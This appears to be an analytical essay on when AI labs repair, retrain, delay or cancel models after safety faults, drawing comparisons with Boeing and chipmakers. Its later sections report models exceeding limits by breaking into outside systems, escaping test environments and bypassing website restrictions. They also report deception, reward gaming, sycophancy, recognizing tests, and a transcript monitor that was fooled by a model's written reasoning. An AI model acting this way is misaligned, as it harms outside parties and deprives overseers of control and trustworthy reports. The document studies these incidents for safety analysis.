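The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* reports that Nvidia wrote down $908 million, mainly for failed Blackwell parts, or about 3 percent of its $30 billion revenue that quarter. Nvidia (2024) reported that its gross margin fell from 78.4 to 75.1 percent, so the failed parts could account for most of the drop.

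Nvidia had good reason to fix this fault promptly, because it paid for every defective chip itself. The delay also cost it relatively little. Demand for Blackwell exceeded supply, so most customers had to wait anyway, and Nvidia kept selling large numbers of its older Hopper chips. Its total revenue still grew by 15 percent that quarter. In the quarter ending in January 2025, it sold about $11 billion of Blackwell products.

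The problem doesn't seem to have disrupted Nvidia's schedule for later products either. Nvidia followed Blackwell with the improved Blackwell Ultra, and by August 2026 it had the next generation, Vera Rubin, in full production (Nvidia, 2026). A company can release products every year and still delay one to fix a fault, especially if separate teams are already working on the next generation.

However, Blackwell is a poor guide to how companies handle safety faults, because a low yield reduces the manufacturer's own profit, while a model that helps criminals may still work well for everyone who pays for it.

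### Does a rival make a chipmaker innovate faster?

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied the market for personal computer processors from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and its smaller rival AMD made 95 percent of sales. Companies released new products nearly every quarter, and performance doubled about every seven quarters.

Most of these releases reused an existing chip design. Over the twelve years, Intel sold processors based on 20 designs and AMD on 10, an average of one new design about every seven months for Intel and every fourteen for AMD. Each design was used for an average of eight processors with different speeds. Like AI labs with a shared base model, the companies could release products much more often than they paid for a major redesign.

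In Goettler and Gordon's model, each company chooses its price and research spending every quarter. More spending makes an improvement more likely. A company that has fallen behind can catch up more easily because it benefits from its rival's discoveries. Consumers compare new processors with the computer they already own and may wait if they expect something better soon. The researchers fitted the model to actual prices, market shares and rates of improvement, then used it to calculate what would have happened without AMD.

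They found that Intel would have improved its processors 4.2 percent faster as a monopolist, which would have brought each doubling of performance forward by less than a month. Buyers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because prices would have been 50 percent higher.

The result depends on processors lasting for years. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases were replacements, so Intel had to persuade people to give up chips that still worked. A monopolist could charge more for each upgrade, which gave it a stronger reason to make faster chips. If many more people had been buying their first computer, Intel would have innovated more slowly without AMD than with it. Goettler and Gordon also found that ignoring processors' durability reverses the effect of competition on innovation.

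AI customers mostly pay by subscription or per use, so a lab can keep earning money from an old model without selling an upgrade. The case where goods don't last is therefore a better comparison, and it suggests that competition makes labs improve their models faster. Zhang and colleagues' release game has a similar result, with competing labs releasing more often than a cartel. However, Goettler and Gordon measure how fast products improve, not how often companies release them, and their model doesn't include safety faults.

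### How the three industries compare

The entries below are approximate, and those for AI describe models that customers use on the lab's own or rented servers.

| | Airliner | Processor | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | About $3 billion for a derivative and $10 billion for a new design, by 2011 estimates | Often hundreds of millions of dollars for an advanced design, plus masks | Roughly $400 million to $1 billion for the largest final training runs of 2026, plus other research |
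| Cost per unit sold | Tens of millions of dollars, falling with experience | From tens of dollars for a PC chip to thousands for an AI chip | Almost nothing to copy, but inference costs money with every use |
| Economic life | Decades of production for a successful design | A few years on sale and longer in use | Half the market share gone in about twelve weeks, and about 16 months in service |
| Repair after sale | Software updates and physical work on each plane | Microcode for some faults and replacement for others | The lab can change, restrict or withdraw the model remotely |
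| Liability | Well-established claims for deaths and for airlines' losses | Mainly warranties and consumer claims | Few court decisions so far |
| Outside approval | A regulator must certify the design before passengers can fly | No general approval of whether the design works correctly | No routine approval in the United States, although the government restricted two models in June 2026 |

The difference in economic life affects how a company responds to a serious fault. The MAX was off the market for 20 months, but Boeing could then sell essentially the same plane to many of the same customers. At the decay and growth rates used earlier, a 20-month delay would eliminate about 93 percent of a frontier model's lifetime revenue. A lab facing such a long repair would almost certainly cancel the model and put the work into its successor.

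Most AI repairs are much faster than repairs to aircraft or chips. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and returned it with a new safeguard in 19 days. A lab can replace a model for every user at once, so a fault may need only a new filter rather than a recall. This makes late repairs cheaper, so labs should be less reluctant to make them than Boeing was to redesign the MAX.

Easy repairs can also encourage a lab to release a model too soon, because it has less reason to spend another month looking for faults it can correct later. Fixing faults after release may work well for minor errors that users notice and report. It is much riskier for faults that users don't notice or that cause permanent harm before the lab can respond. It fails if the lab has published the weights or someone has stolen them, because the lab can no longer change or withdraw every copy.

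Boeing's experience with Southwest applies to AI more directly. A lab might promise business customers that a new version will behave like the old one, or agree to pay them if it arrives late. Such a promise would add to the cost of any safety change that altered the model's behavior or delayed its release. The lab could avoid this by writing an exemption for safety changes into the contract.

Outside approval also affects who decides when a repair is good enough. Boeing could not return the MAX to service until regulators were satisfied, even though each month on the ground cost it a lot of money. A lab that finds a fault on its own can usually make that decision itself, while losing sales to rivals.

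## Do labs resist retraining when a safety fault is found late?

Labs have disclosed several safety faults that they found only after finishing much of a model's training. They usually responded quickly with filters, new instructions or a return to earlier weights, and left more expensive repairs to the next model. A lab that ignored its past spending would often do the same, so these responses don't necessarily show a reluctance to retrain.

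### Five remedies, from cheapest to most expensive

| Remedy | Faults it can reach | Known time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict use or add a filter | Requests and actions that a monitor can recognize | Hours for new instructions to GPT-4o, and 19 days for Fable 5's new safeguard |
| Return to an earlier version or checkpoint | Faults the model has learned since then | About 24 hours for GPT-4o, and three days of lost training for Mythos Preview |
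| Repeat part of post-training | Habits that more training can change | Not public |
| Repeat all of post-training | Faults from rewards or tasks used throughout post-training | Not public |
| Repeat pretraining | Knowledge and habits from the original data | Up to roughly $400 million to $1 billion for the largest models of 2026 |

Lost sales can change this order. Withdrawing a model takes almost no work, but the lab loses the revenue from it while it is unavailable.

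A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the fault remains for anyone who bypasses the filter or has permission to use the model without it.

Labs save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and can restart from one. This helps if the model learned the fault late. OpenAI tested several checkpoints from an o3 training run, using invented documents to teach the model that automatic graders preferred one way of writing code and that the law required another. Later checkpoints chose the graders' preferred way more often, so an earlier one would have had less of this fault.

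Going back to an earlier point in training can also make a model worse. Anthropic measured how often its models explained away evidence that they should stop what they were doing, which it calls biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning (the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results) and 1.7 near the end.

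Repeating part of post-training can remove much of a fault. Anthropic took a checkpoint of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning, when its biased reasoning score was 5.2, and continued training it with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. The score fell to 2.8, while the released version scored 4.1.

Some labs also train for safety separately, which could make this kind of repair cheaper. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers trained two language models from the same pretrained checkpoint, one for general ability and one for safety, then trained a final model to learn from both. A lab that works this way could probably redo only the safety model and the final step.

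A fault that began in pretraining doesn't always require a new base model. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the threats to internet text that portrays AI as evil. Anthropic says its newer models no longer behave this way. Changes to pretraining or later training could explain the improvement.

Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers who have a model's weights can usually undo existing protections with a few hundred steps of further training. A lab that plans to publish the weights may therefore have to keep the knowledge out of the base model from the start.

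### When is retraining worthwhile?

Under the earlier repair rule, a lab should retrain a model if the harm avoided by retraining is greater than the combined cost of the new training and the delay. Most repairs remove only part of the risk, so the lab should also compare them with one another. A more expensive repair is worthwhile only if the extra harm it avoids exceeds its extra cost.

Suppose a lab finds a fault just before releasing the model from the earlier delay example, which would earn $708 million after serving costs. Releasing the model unrepaired would cause $400 million of expected harm, counting harm to everyone. The delay costs come from the earlier example, but the repair costs and the share of harm each option avoids are invented.

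| Choice | Cost of the work | Cost of delay or lost sales | Harm avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a filter (one week) | $2 million | $22 million | $200 million | $176 million |
| Repeat part of post-training (one month) | $30 million | $90 million | $360 million | $240 million |
| Repeat pretraining (three months) | $500 million | $237 million | $396 million | −$341 million |
| Cancel the model | None | $708 million | $400 million | −$308 million |

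The lab should repeat part of post-training. This costs $96 million more than the filter but avoids another $160 million of harm.

Repeating pretraining is never the best choice here, because cancelling the model costs less and avoids all the harm. If the expected harm were above about $5.9 billion, cancelling would also be better than relying on more post-training.

The table omits what the lab originally spent on the model, which matters only as a guide to the cost of repeating the work. If pretraining cost $50 million instead of $500 million, the lab would have a net gain of $109 million from repeating it.

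If the lab expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, the filter would save it $20 million but cost $24 million, and repeating part of post-training would save it $36 million but cost $120 million. It would therefore release the model unrepaired, even if it ignored sunk costs.

### How to recognize a sunk-cost error

The earlier comparison of two equally good models, one of which cost more to train because of hardware failures, also applies to late repairs. Suppose both models have equally serious faults and need the same $50 million repair. If the lab repairs the cheaper model but releases the more expensive one with its fault, and no other difference explains the choice, it has made a sunk-cost error.

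The comparison has to account for sales, because expensive models usually have more customers, so a delay costs more and a fault can harm more people. The researcher would also need estimates of the repair cost and the harm that were made before the lab decided what to do, because managers might adjust their estimates afterwards to justify the decision.

Sunk costs could also make a lab too willing to pay for repairs. It might keep repairing a model that it should cancel, like the students in Arkes and Blumer's experiment who wanted to finish an inferior plane. It would be most reluctant about remedies that discard its earlier work, such as replacing the base model.

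In 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its transcripts and employees for an investigation of security incidents. An investigator with similar access to training budgets and release decisions could look for cases where a lab resisted retraining after finding a safety fault late.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

The best-known repair of a released model took only a few days. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behavior could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

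By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new technical problems.

OpenAI thinks several changes may have combined to cause the fault, though each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Returning to the old version removed all the changes at once, so OpenAI didn't need to know which one was responsible. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

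OpenAI could have stopped the update before launch. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but the automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call."

OpenAI doesn't mention training costs as a reason for launching the update. It seems to have underestimated the harm rather than overestimated the cost of repair. It abandoned the update within days of recognizing the problem.

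This is weak evidence about how OpenAI would treat a fault in a new base model. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, each with its own post-training, so OpenAI probably gave up only a small part of what it had spent on the model. It also had a working replacement ready, whereas a lab with a faulty new flagship may have only an older, less capable model to return to.

### Training errors found afterwards

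In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" during reinforcement learning, even in tasks that never mentioned one, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, restarted from a checkpoint without these behaviors, and changed the tasks so that the model wouldn't learn them again.

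Anthropic handled another error in training Mythos Preview differently. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish this text, because a model might learn to hide its actual reasoning. But the system that assigned rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of the model's training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

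The same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error near the end of Opus 4.6's training had already exposed a much smaller amount of its reasoning to the reward system. Opus 4's reasoning had also been visible to the reward system, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear that it wanted to avoid this.

Anthropic responded by improving its process for later models. In April 2026, it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use for problems such as rewards that models could earn by cheating, and reinstated those tasks only after fixing them. Its account does not mention retraining the models affected by the chain-of-thought errors.

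The company handled two faults in Mythos Preview differently, though it had spent heavily on the model in both cases. It restarted training for one fault, when that meant losing three days of work. It did not retrain to remove the effects of the chain-of-thought error, which would probably have meant repeating much more of post-training. The difference in the amount of work to be repeated is enough to explain the two decisions.

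The expected benefits probably differed too. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic did not rely much on chains of thought in its main argument that its models were safe. The errors still made it harder to know whether a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions, which matters more as models become more dangerous.

Preventing the error would have taken much less effort. Redwood Research guesses, from outside the company, that someone could have noticed it in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of work. A process that caught most such errors before training might have taken one person a couple of weeks to build.

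### What Anthropic did after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth incident. The models were Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6, and a research model. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic did not intend the research model for general release. The tests ran without the safeguards used on Anthropic's generally released models, and a configuration error had left the test systems connected to the internet.

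Anthropic first paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It also built a monitor that stops a model when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some of the riskier tasks remained suspended.

Anthropic's September assessment doesn't describe any withdrawal or retraining of the released models. Anthropic considered the behavior unlikely in ordinary use and expected the safeguards on its released models to provide further protection. It tested those safeguards on records of the first three incidents and found that the filters for cybersecurity misuse would have blocked all three.

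Other safeguards did less well. A filter in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two of the incidents but blocked only 7 percent of the research model's actions. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the systems were simulated, which was the fault it was supposed to catch. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

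Anthropic had newer models to test by September, and they behaved better in simulations based on the incidents:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Tried to leave its test environment | Average biased reasoning score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | About 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 1.6 |

These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the exercises were designed to provoke bad behavior. But they suggest that the fault is less common in the newer models, though still present.

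Anthropic could have released a safer version of Mythos 5 without retraining. It had trained two versions, one of them on early forms of tasks that teach a model to accept failure when it can't finish a job legitimately. The other was trained without those tasks and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. This second version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between previous training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

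Anthropic now calls the removal of those tasks a mistake and says "we won't accept this sort of compromise" with more powerful models. It had already paid to train both versions, so neither sunk costs nor the price of retraining can explain its choice. It probably chose as it did because the evidence about the risk was weak and it preferred the version that customers would like more. The same reasons could lead a lab to release a faulty model even if training were free.

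Anthropic again restricted its models' access after disclosing more problems in October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use, and that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic also planned to improve monitoring and report more often on its models' behavior, according to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

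### When the next model is the better repair

By the time a lab understands a fault, it often has a replacement model almost ready, so repairing the old one may do little good. A chipmaker may similarly leave a known error in a chip and correct it in the next design.

Suppose a released model causes $20 million of expected harm a month. A repair would take one month and cost $50 million. The model would stay on sale during the repair, so there would be no delay cost. If a successor without the fault arrives in six months and every user moves to it immediately, the repair avoids five months of harm, or $100 million. If the successor arrives in two months, the repair avoids only $20 million of harm. The repair is worthwhile only if the successor is more than three and a half months away.

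But many users don't switch immediately. If use of the old model declines at the OpenRouter rate of 3.2 log points a year, the model will cause about $75 million of further harm, equivalent to nearly four months at its original level. With a successor two months away, the repair would then avoid about $95 million of harm, more than its $50 million cost.

The lab can avoid most of this harm by quickly moving users to the successor instead of repairing the old model. That is easy in an app like ChatGPT but slower in the API, although OpenAI's notice policy makes an exception for safety.

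A successor doesn't solve the problem if it has the same fault. If the lab builds it on the same base model, it may inherit dangerous knowledge or habits from pretraining. Labs can also pass on faults by training a new model on an older one's answers. Redwood Research warns that this could happen with the chain-of-thought errors, because a future model trained on the affected models' reasoning might partly inherit a tendency to hide its own reasoning.

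A fault in a base model can justify a much more expensive repair, because several versions may depend on that model. A new $400 million base that avoids $150 million of harm in each version is worthwhile only if the lab builds at least three versions on it. If the lab already plans to train a new base, the only extra cost is the safety work added to that run.

### Why early safety work is cheaper

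Filtering pretraining data can add very little to the cost of a training run. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about potentially dangerous biology before training language models with 6.9 billion weights. They first searched the data for 6,178 technical terms, and more than 90 percent of documents contained too few to need further checks. In the more selective version of the filter, a small language model decided which of the remaining documents to remove.

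The most demanding version of the filtering used 0.83 percent as much computing power as training the model. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips. At the same percentage, filtering the data for a $500 million pretraining run would cost about $4 million, compared with $500 million to repeat the run. Filtering would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of having to repeat the run by at least 0.83 percentage points, not counting staff costs or any loss of useful data.

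Filtering could add a smaller percentage to the computing power needed to train frontier models. About 70 percent of the computing power for filtering went into preparing examples and training the filter, which a lab doesn't have to repeat for every document. A larger model also needs more computing power to learn from each document, while the computing power needed to filter that document stays the same.

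The filtered models scored about 30 percent on tests of the unwanted knowledge, compared with 40 percent for an unfiltered model, and did about as well on general tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times as many as models with the best existing post-training protections did. But they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, and they were far smaller than frontier models.

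Labs may not have to start safety interventions at the beginning of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful documents to explain the dangers and added examples of refusing harmful requests. They trained some models on this material from the start, and others on only safe text for the first 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, or for all of it.

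When models generated answers in the ordinary way, the safest were usually those that first saw the new material after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. Models trained only on safe text were the least safe before post-training. Introducing the material earlier worked better with a method that used warning labels from training to avoid harmful answers. Adding it from the start didn't reduce the models' general abilities.

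These results suggest that a late repair might cost less than full retraining. If a lab could restart a $500 million pretraining run from a checkpoint 60 percent of the way through, it would repeat only about $200 million of work. But the models in this study had been trained only on safe text up to that point. A lab with a faulty model would restart from a checkpoint already trained on harmful text, so the repair might not work as well.

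Filtering also requires a lab to know what to look for. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing duplicate text, sexual content and sensitive personal information, but defers more targeted filtering for individual harms until future training.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. A model can't easily reconstruct detailed scientific facts it has never seen, but it may learn to be rude or comply with harmful requests without many direct examples. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering worked for biology, when other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to misuse. So filtering probably would not have prevented the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. To prevent faults like that, a lab has to check the tasks and rewards before reinforcement learning begins.

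## What have labs done when safety concerns held up a release?

Labs have postponed, restricted and cancelled models for safety reasons, but have also released models after very little testing. The table lists five safety delays that the labs explained in public. It excludes the delays the US government imposed in June 2026.

| Model | Stage when the lab held it back | Stated reason | Length of the delay | What customers could use instead |
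|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2022–23) | Initial training finished | Safety testing and further training | About seven months | ChatGPT, on an older model |
| OpenAI's open-weight model (July 2025) | About a week before release | Nobody can recall published weights | About three weeks | OpenAI's closed models and rivals' open ones |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Finished and in use at about 40 organizations | Misuse for cyberattacks | Nine weeks until a similar model went on general sale | Opus and smaller models |
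| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | In development | Possibly critical hacking ability | Several weeks | GPT-5.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Internal testing, shortly before launch | Deception and exceeding instructions | Cancelled, with a successor 50 days later | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol |

### GPT-4 and the open-weight model

OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model on March 14, 2023. It said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer, partly by having outside experts look for dangerous behavior. OpenAI probably lost little business by waiting, because no rival sold a comparable model.

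Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in February 2023 that, while OpenAI held back GPT-4, some people at the company feared a rival would launch a chatbot first. That was one reason OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT, which used an older model, in November 2022.

The 2025 delay involved a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. OpenAI had already postponed it once. On July 11, a week before the new date, chief executive Sam Altman postponed it again. AINews quotes him as saying he was "not yet sure how long it will take us." OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that he postponed it because OpenAI couldn't retract the weights after publishing them.

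OpenAI released the model on August 5 under the name gpt-oss. It reported that it had trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and that even these stayed below its threshold for high risk. The delay did OpenAI little commercial harm because it was giving the model away, although rivals such as Moonshot AI were releasing strong open models at the same time.

### Reports of shorter tests

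In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process," but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

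The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations faster and that it was confident in its methods.

Automation can explain part of the change, since a computer can run thousands of prepared questions overnight. It helps less with dangers nobody has thought to write a question about, the kind the GPT-4 tester described. Both reports rely heavily on anonymous sources, so it is hard to tell how much testing OpenAI gave up. They describe pressure from launch dates and competitors, and neither suggests that OpenAI hurried because of what it had already spent on training.

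### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous for general release. It offered the model to about 40 organizations through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for defensive cybersecurity. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the partners. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable models.

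Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes it as a safer version of Mythos.

At the decay and growth rates used earlier, a nine-week delay would cost a developer about a quarter of a model's lifetime revenue. Anthropic probably lost much less, because sales of its older models were growing fast. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the program would also appeal to companies' chief security officers. After covering the first $100 million of participants' costs, Anthropic could charge them about five times as much as for Opus, according to early estimates.

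Anthropic may have had another reason to restrict the model. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the cybersecurity startup Charlemagne Labs, shares the company's concern about misuse but thinks Anthropic probably didn't have enough chips to serve such a large model to everyone. If he is right, a general release would have used chips needed to serve paying customers of other models, and the safety delay cost Anthropic little or nothing.

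### When should defenders get a model first?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the choice that Anthropic faced with Mythos. A lab can release a new AI model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks before everyone else, or withhold it from both defenders and attackers for all of the 48 weeks covered by the analysis. The two sides then race over one to three software flaws.

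A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work out the flaw by studying a shipped patch. Each side attempts one step each week, and a better AI model raises that side's chance of success. Users take about nine weeks to install a patch, so an attacker can still do some damage after it ships.

The study's estimates for Anthropic's models imply these average times for a single flaw, leaving aside attackers who study the patch:

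| Who has which model | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has a working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defenders have Mythos Preview, attackers have Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to everyone would save defenders three weeks and attackers more than four and a half weeks. If only defenders have it, they usually finish before attackers do. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from getting a better model before attackers, and gain very little when both sides get it at the same time.

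For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the lab's best choice was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. With one flaw, the best period was 12 weeks. When the researchers varied their estimates at random, early access for defenders remained the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the model.

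The direction of this result is more convincing than the number of weeks. GPT-5.1 guessed the chances of success by playing five security experts and reading published test results. Nobody outside the labs knows what a week's delay costs, so the researchers tried a range of values and picked one for which a limited period of early access beats both immediate release and no release at all. At that value, withholding the model for a week costs the lab a twentieth of the damage an attacker does in a week with an unpatched flaw.

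The model also assumes that the lab cares about defenders' losses as much as its own. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a lab considering only its own losses may choose too short a period.

Competition is the largest omission. A 24-week delay from April 7 would have ended on September 22, but OpenAI released a model with critical hacking abilities on September 3. Attackers could have tried to misuse that model while Anthropic was still holding back its own. At the rates used earlier, Anthropic would also have lost more than half of its model's lifetime revenue.

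Safeguards are a cheaper way to keep attackers behind, though the study doesn't model them. If a filter like Fable 5's works, attackers get little from the new model and the lab loses few sales. But filters can fail, as the jailbreak that preceded the government's order against Fable 5 showed.

### OpenAI's pause before GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI didn't find out for a week, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). The company then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security.

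On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, classifies a model as critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. The policy required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards before it continued.

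OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, but limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI told reporters that the release was late by "a certain number of weeks."

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring models during training and testing adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work uses.

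OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools. Suppose this monitoring also adds 20 percent to serving costs and covers all use of the model in the earlier delay example, which brings in $1.18 billion over its life at a 60 percent margin. Serving costs would rise from $472 million to $566 million. The extra $94 million is about what the lab would lose by releasing that model a month late, so permanent safeguards can cost a lab as much as a delay.

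According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the released version of Astra never tried to break into nearby systems in tests based on the Hugging Face incident, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56 percent of them. Some of the improvement came from work that began before the delay, including changes to the pretraining data.

OpenAI seems to have abandoned one unreleased model, which it hasn't named. The model played a key part in the break-in, and Forlini reports that OpenAI has since deactivated it. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever meant to sell it.

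### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Exceeding instructions is especially dangerous in a model that works alone, and people had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement in handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

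OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had already paid to train it. We don't know how much work it gave up. The reinforcement learning run that restarted on August 28 was for future versions of Astra, so it may have produced GPT-6.1 Astra. If so, OpenAI could have lost about a month of post-training, which is far less than a new base model. It could also reuse the data, the methods and probably the base model.

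Cancelling was easier because OpenAI had other products to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and the day after the cancellation the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matched Astra on coding, computer use and professional work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists the model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, 80 percent less than Astra. Sol could keep customers from leaving, but OpenAI would make less money from those who switched from Astra and used the same number of tokens.

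GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

If GPT-6.2 took GPT-6.1's place, customers got their new Astra two and a half to seven weeks late, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1. At the rates used earlier, a delay of that length costs 7 to 19 percent of a model's lifetime revenue. OpenAI's older products would have made up for part of that loss, and GPT-6.2 may also be a better model than GPT-6.1 would have been.

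The cancellation barely affected OpenAI's release schedule. The two Astra releases were 75 days (about 11 weeks) apart, and leading developers typically release a model every 9 to 13 weeks.

It is less clear that customers got a safer model. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra badly misaligned already, and argues that OpenAI is losing ground because the new models only matched its scores on tests that models increasingly recognize. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-6.1's flaws to the public, but its standard for release appears to have been behavior roughly as good as that of the model already on sale.

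### Changes to promises about pausing

Anthropic had promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Axios, Anthropic argues in the update that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, that "could result in a world that is less safe."

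OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and the overall risk doesn't rise much.

Anthropic's argument assumes that rivals will continue no matter what Anthropic does, which is also the main assumption in Tan's pessimistic model of the race between labs. There was a small test of this in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work and Anthropic did not follow. Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). One pause of a few weeks can't show what Anthropic would do if a rival stopped for longer, or if both companies agreed to.

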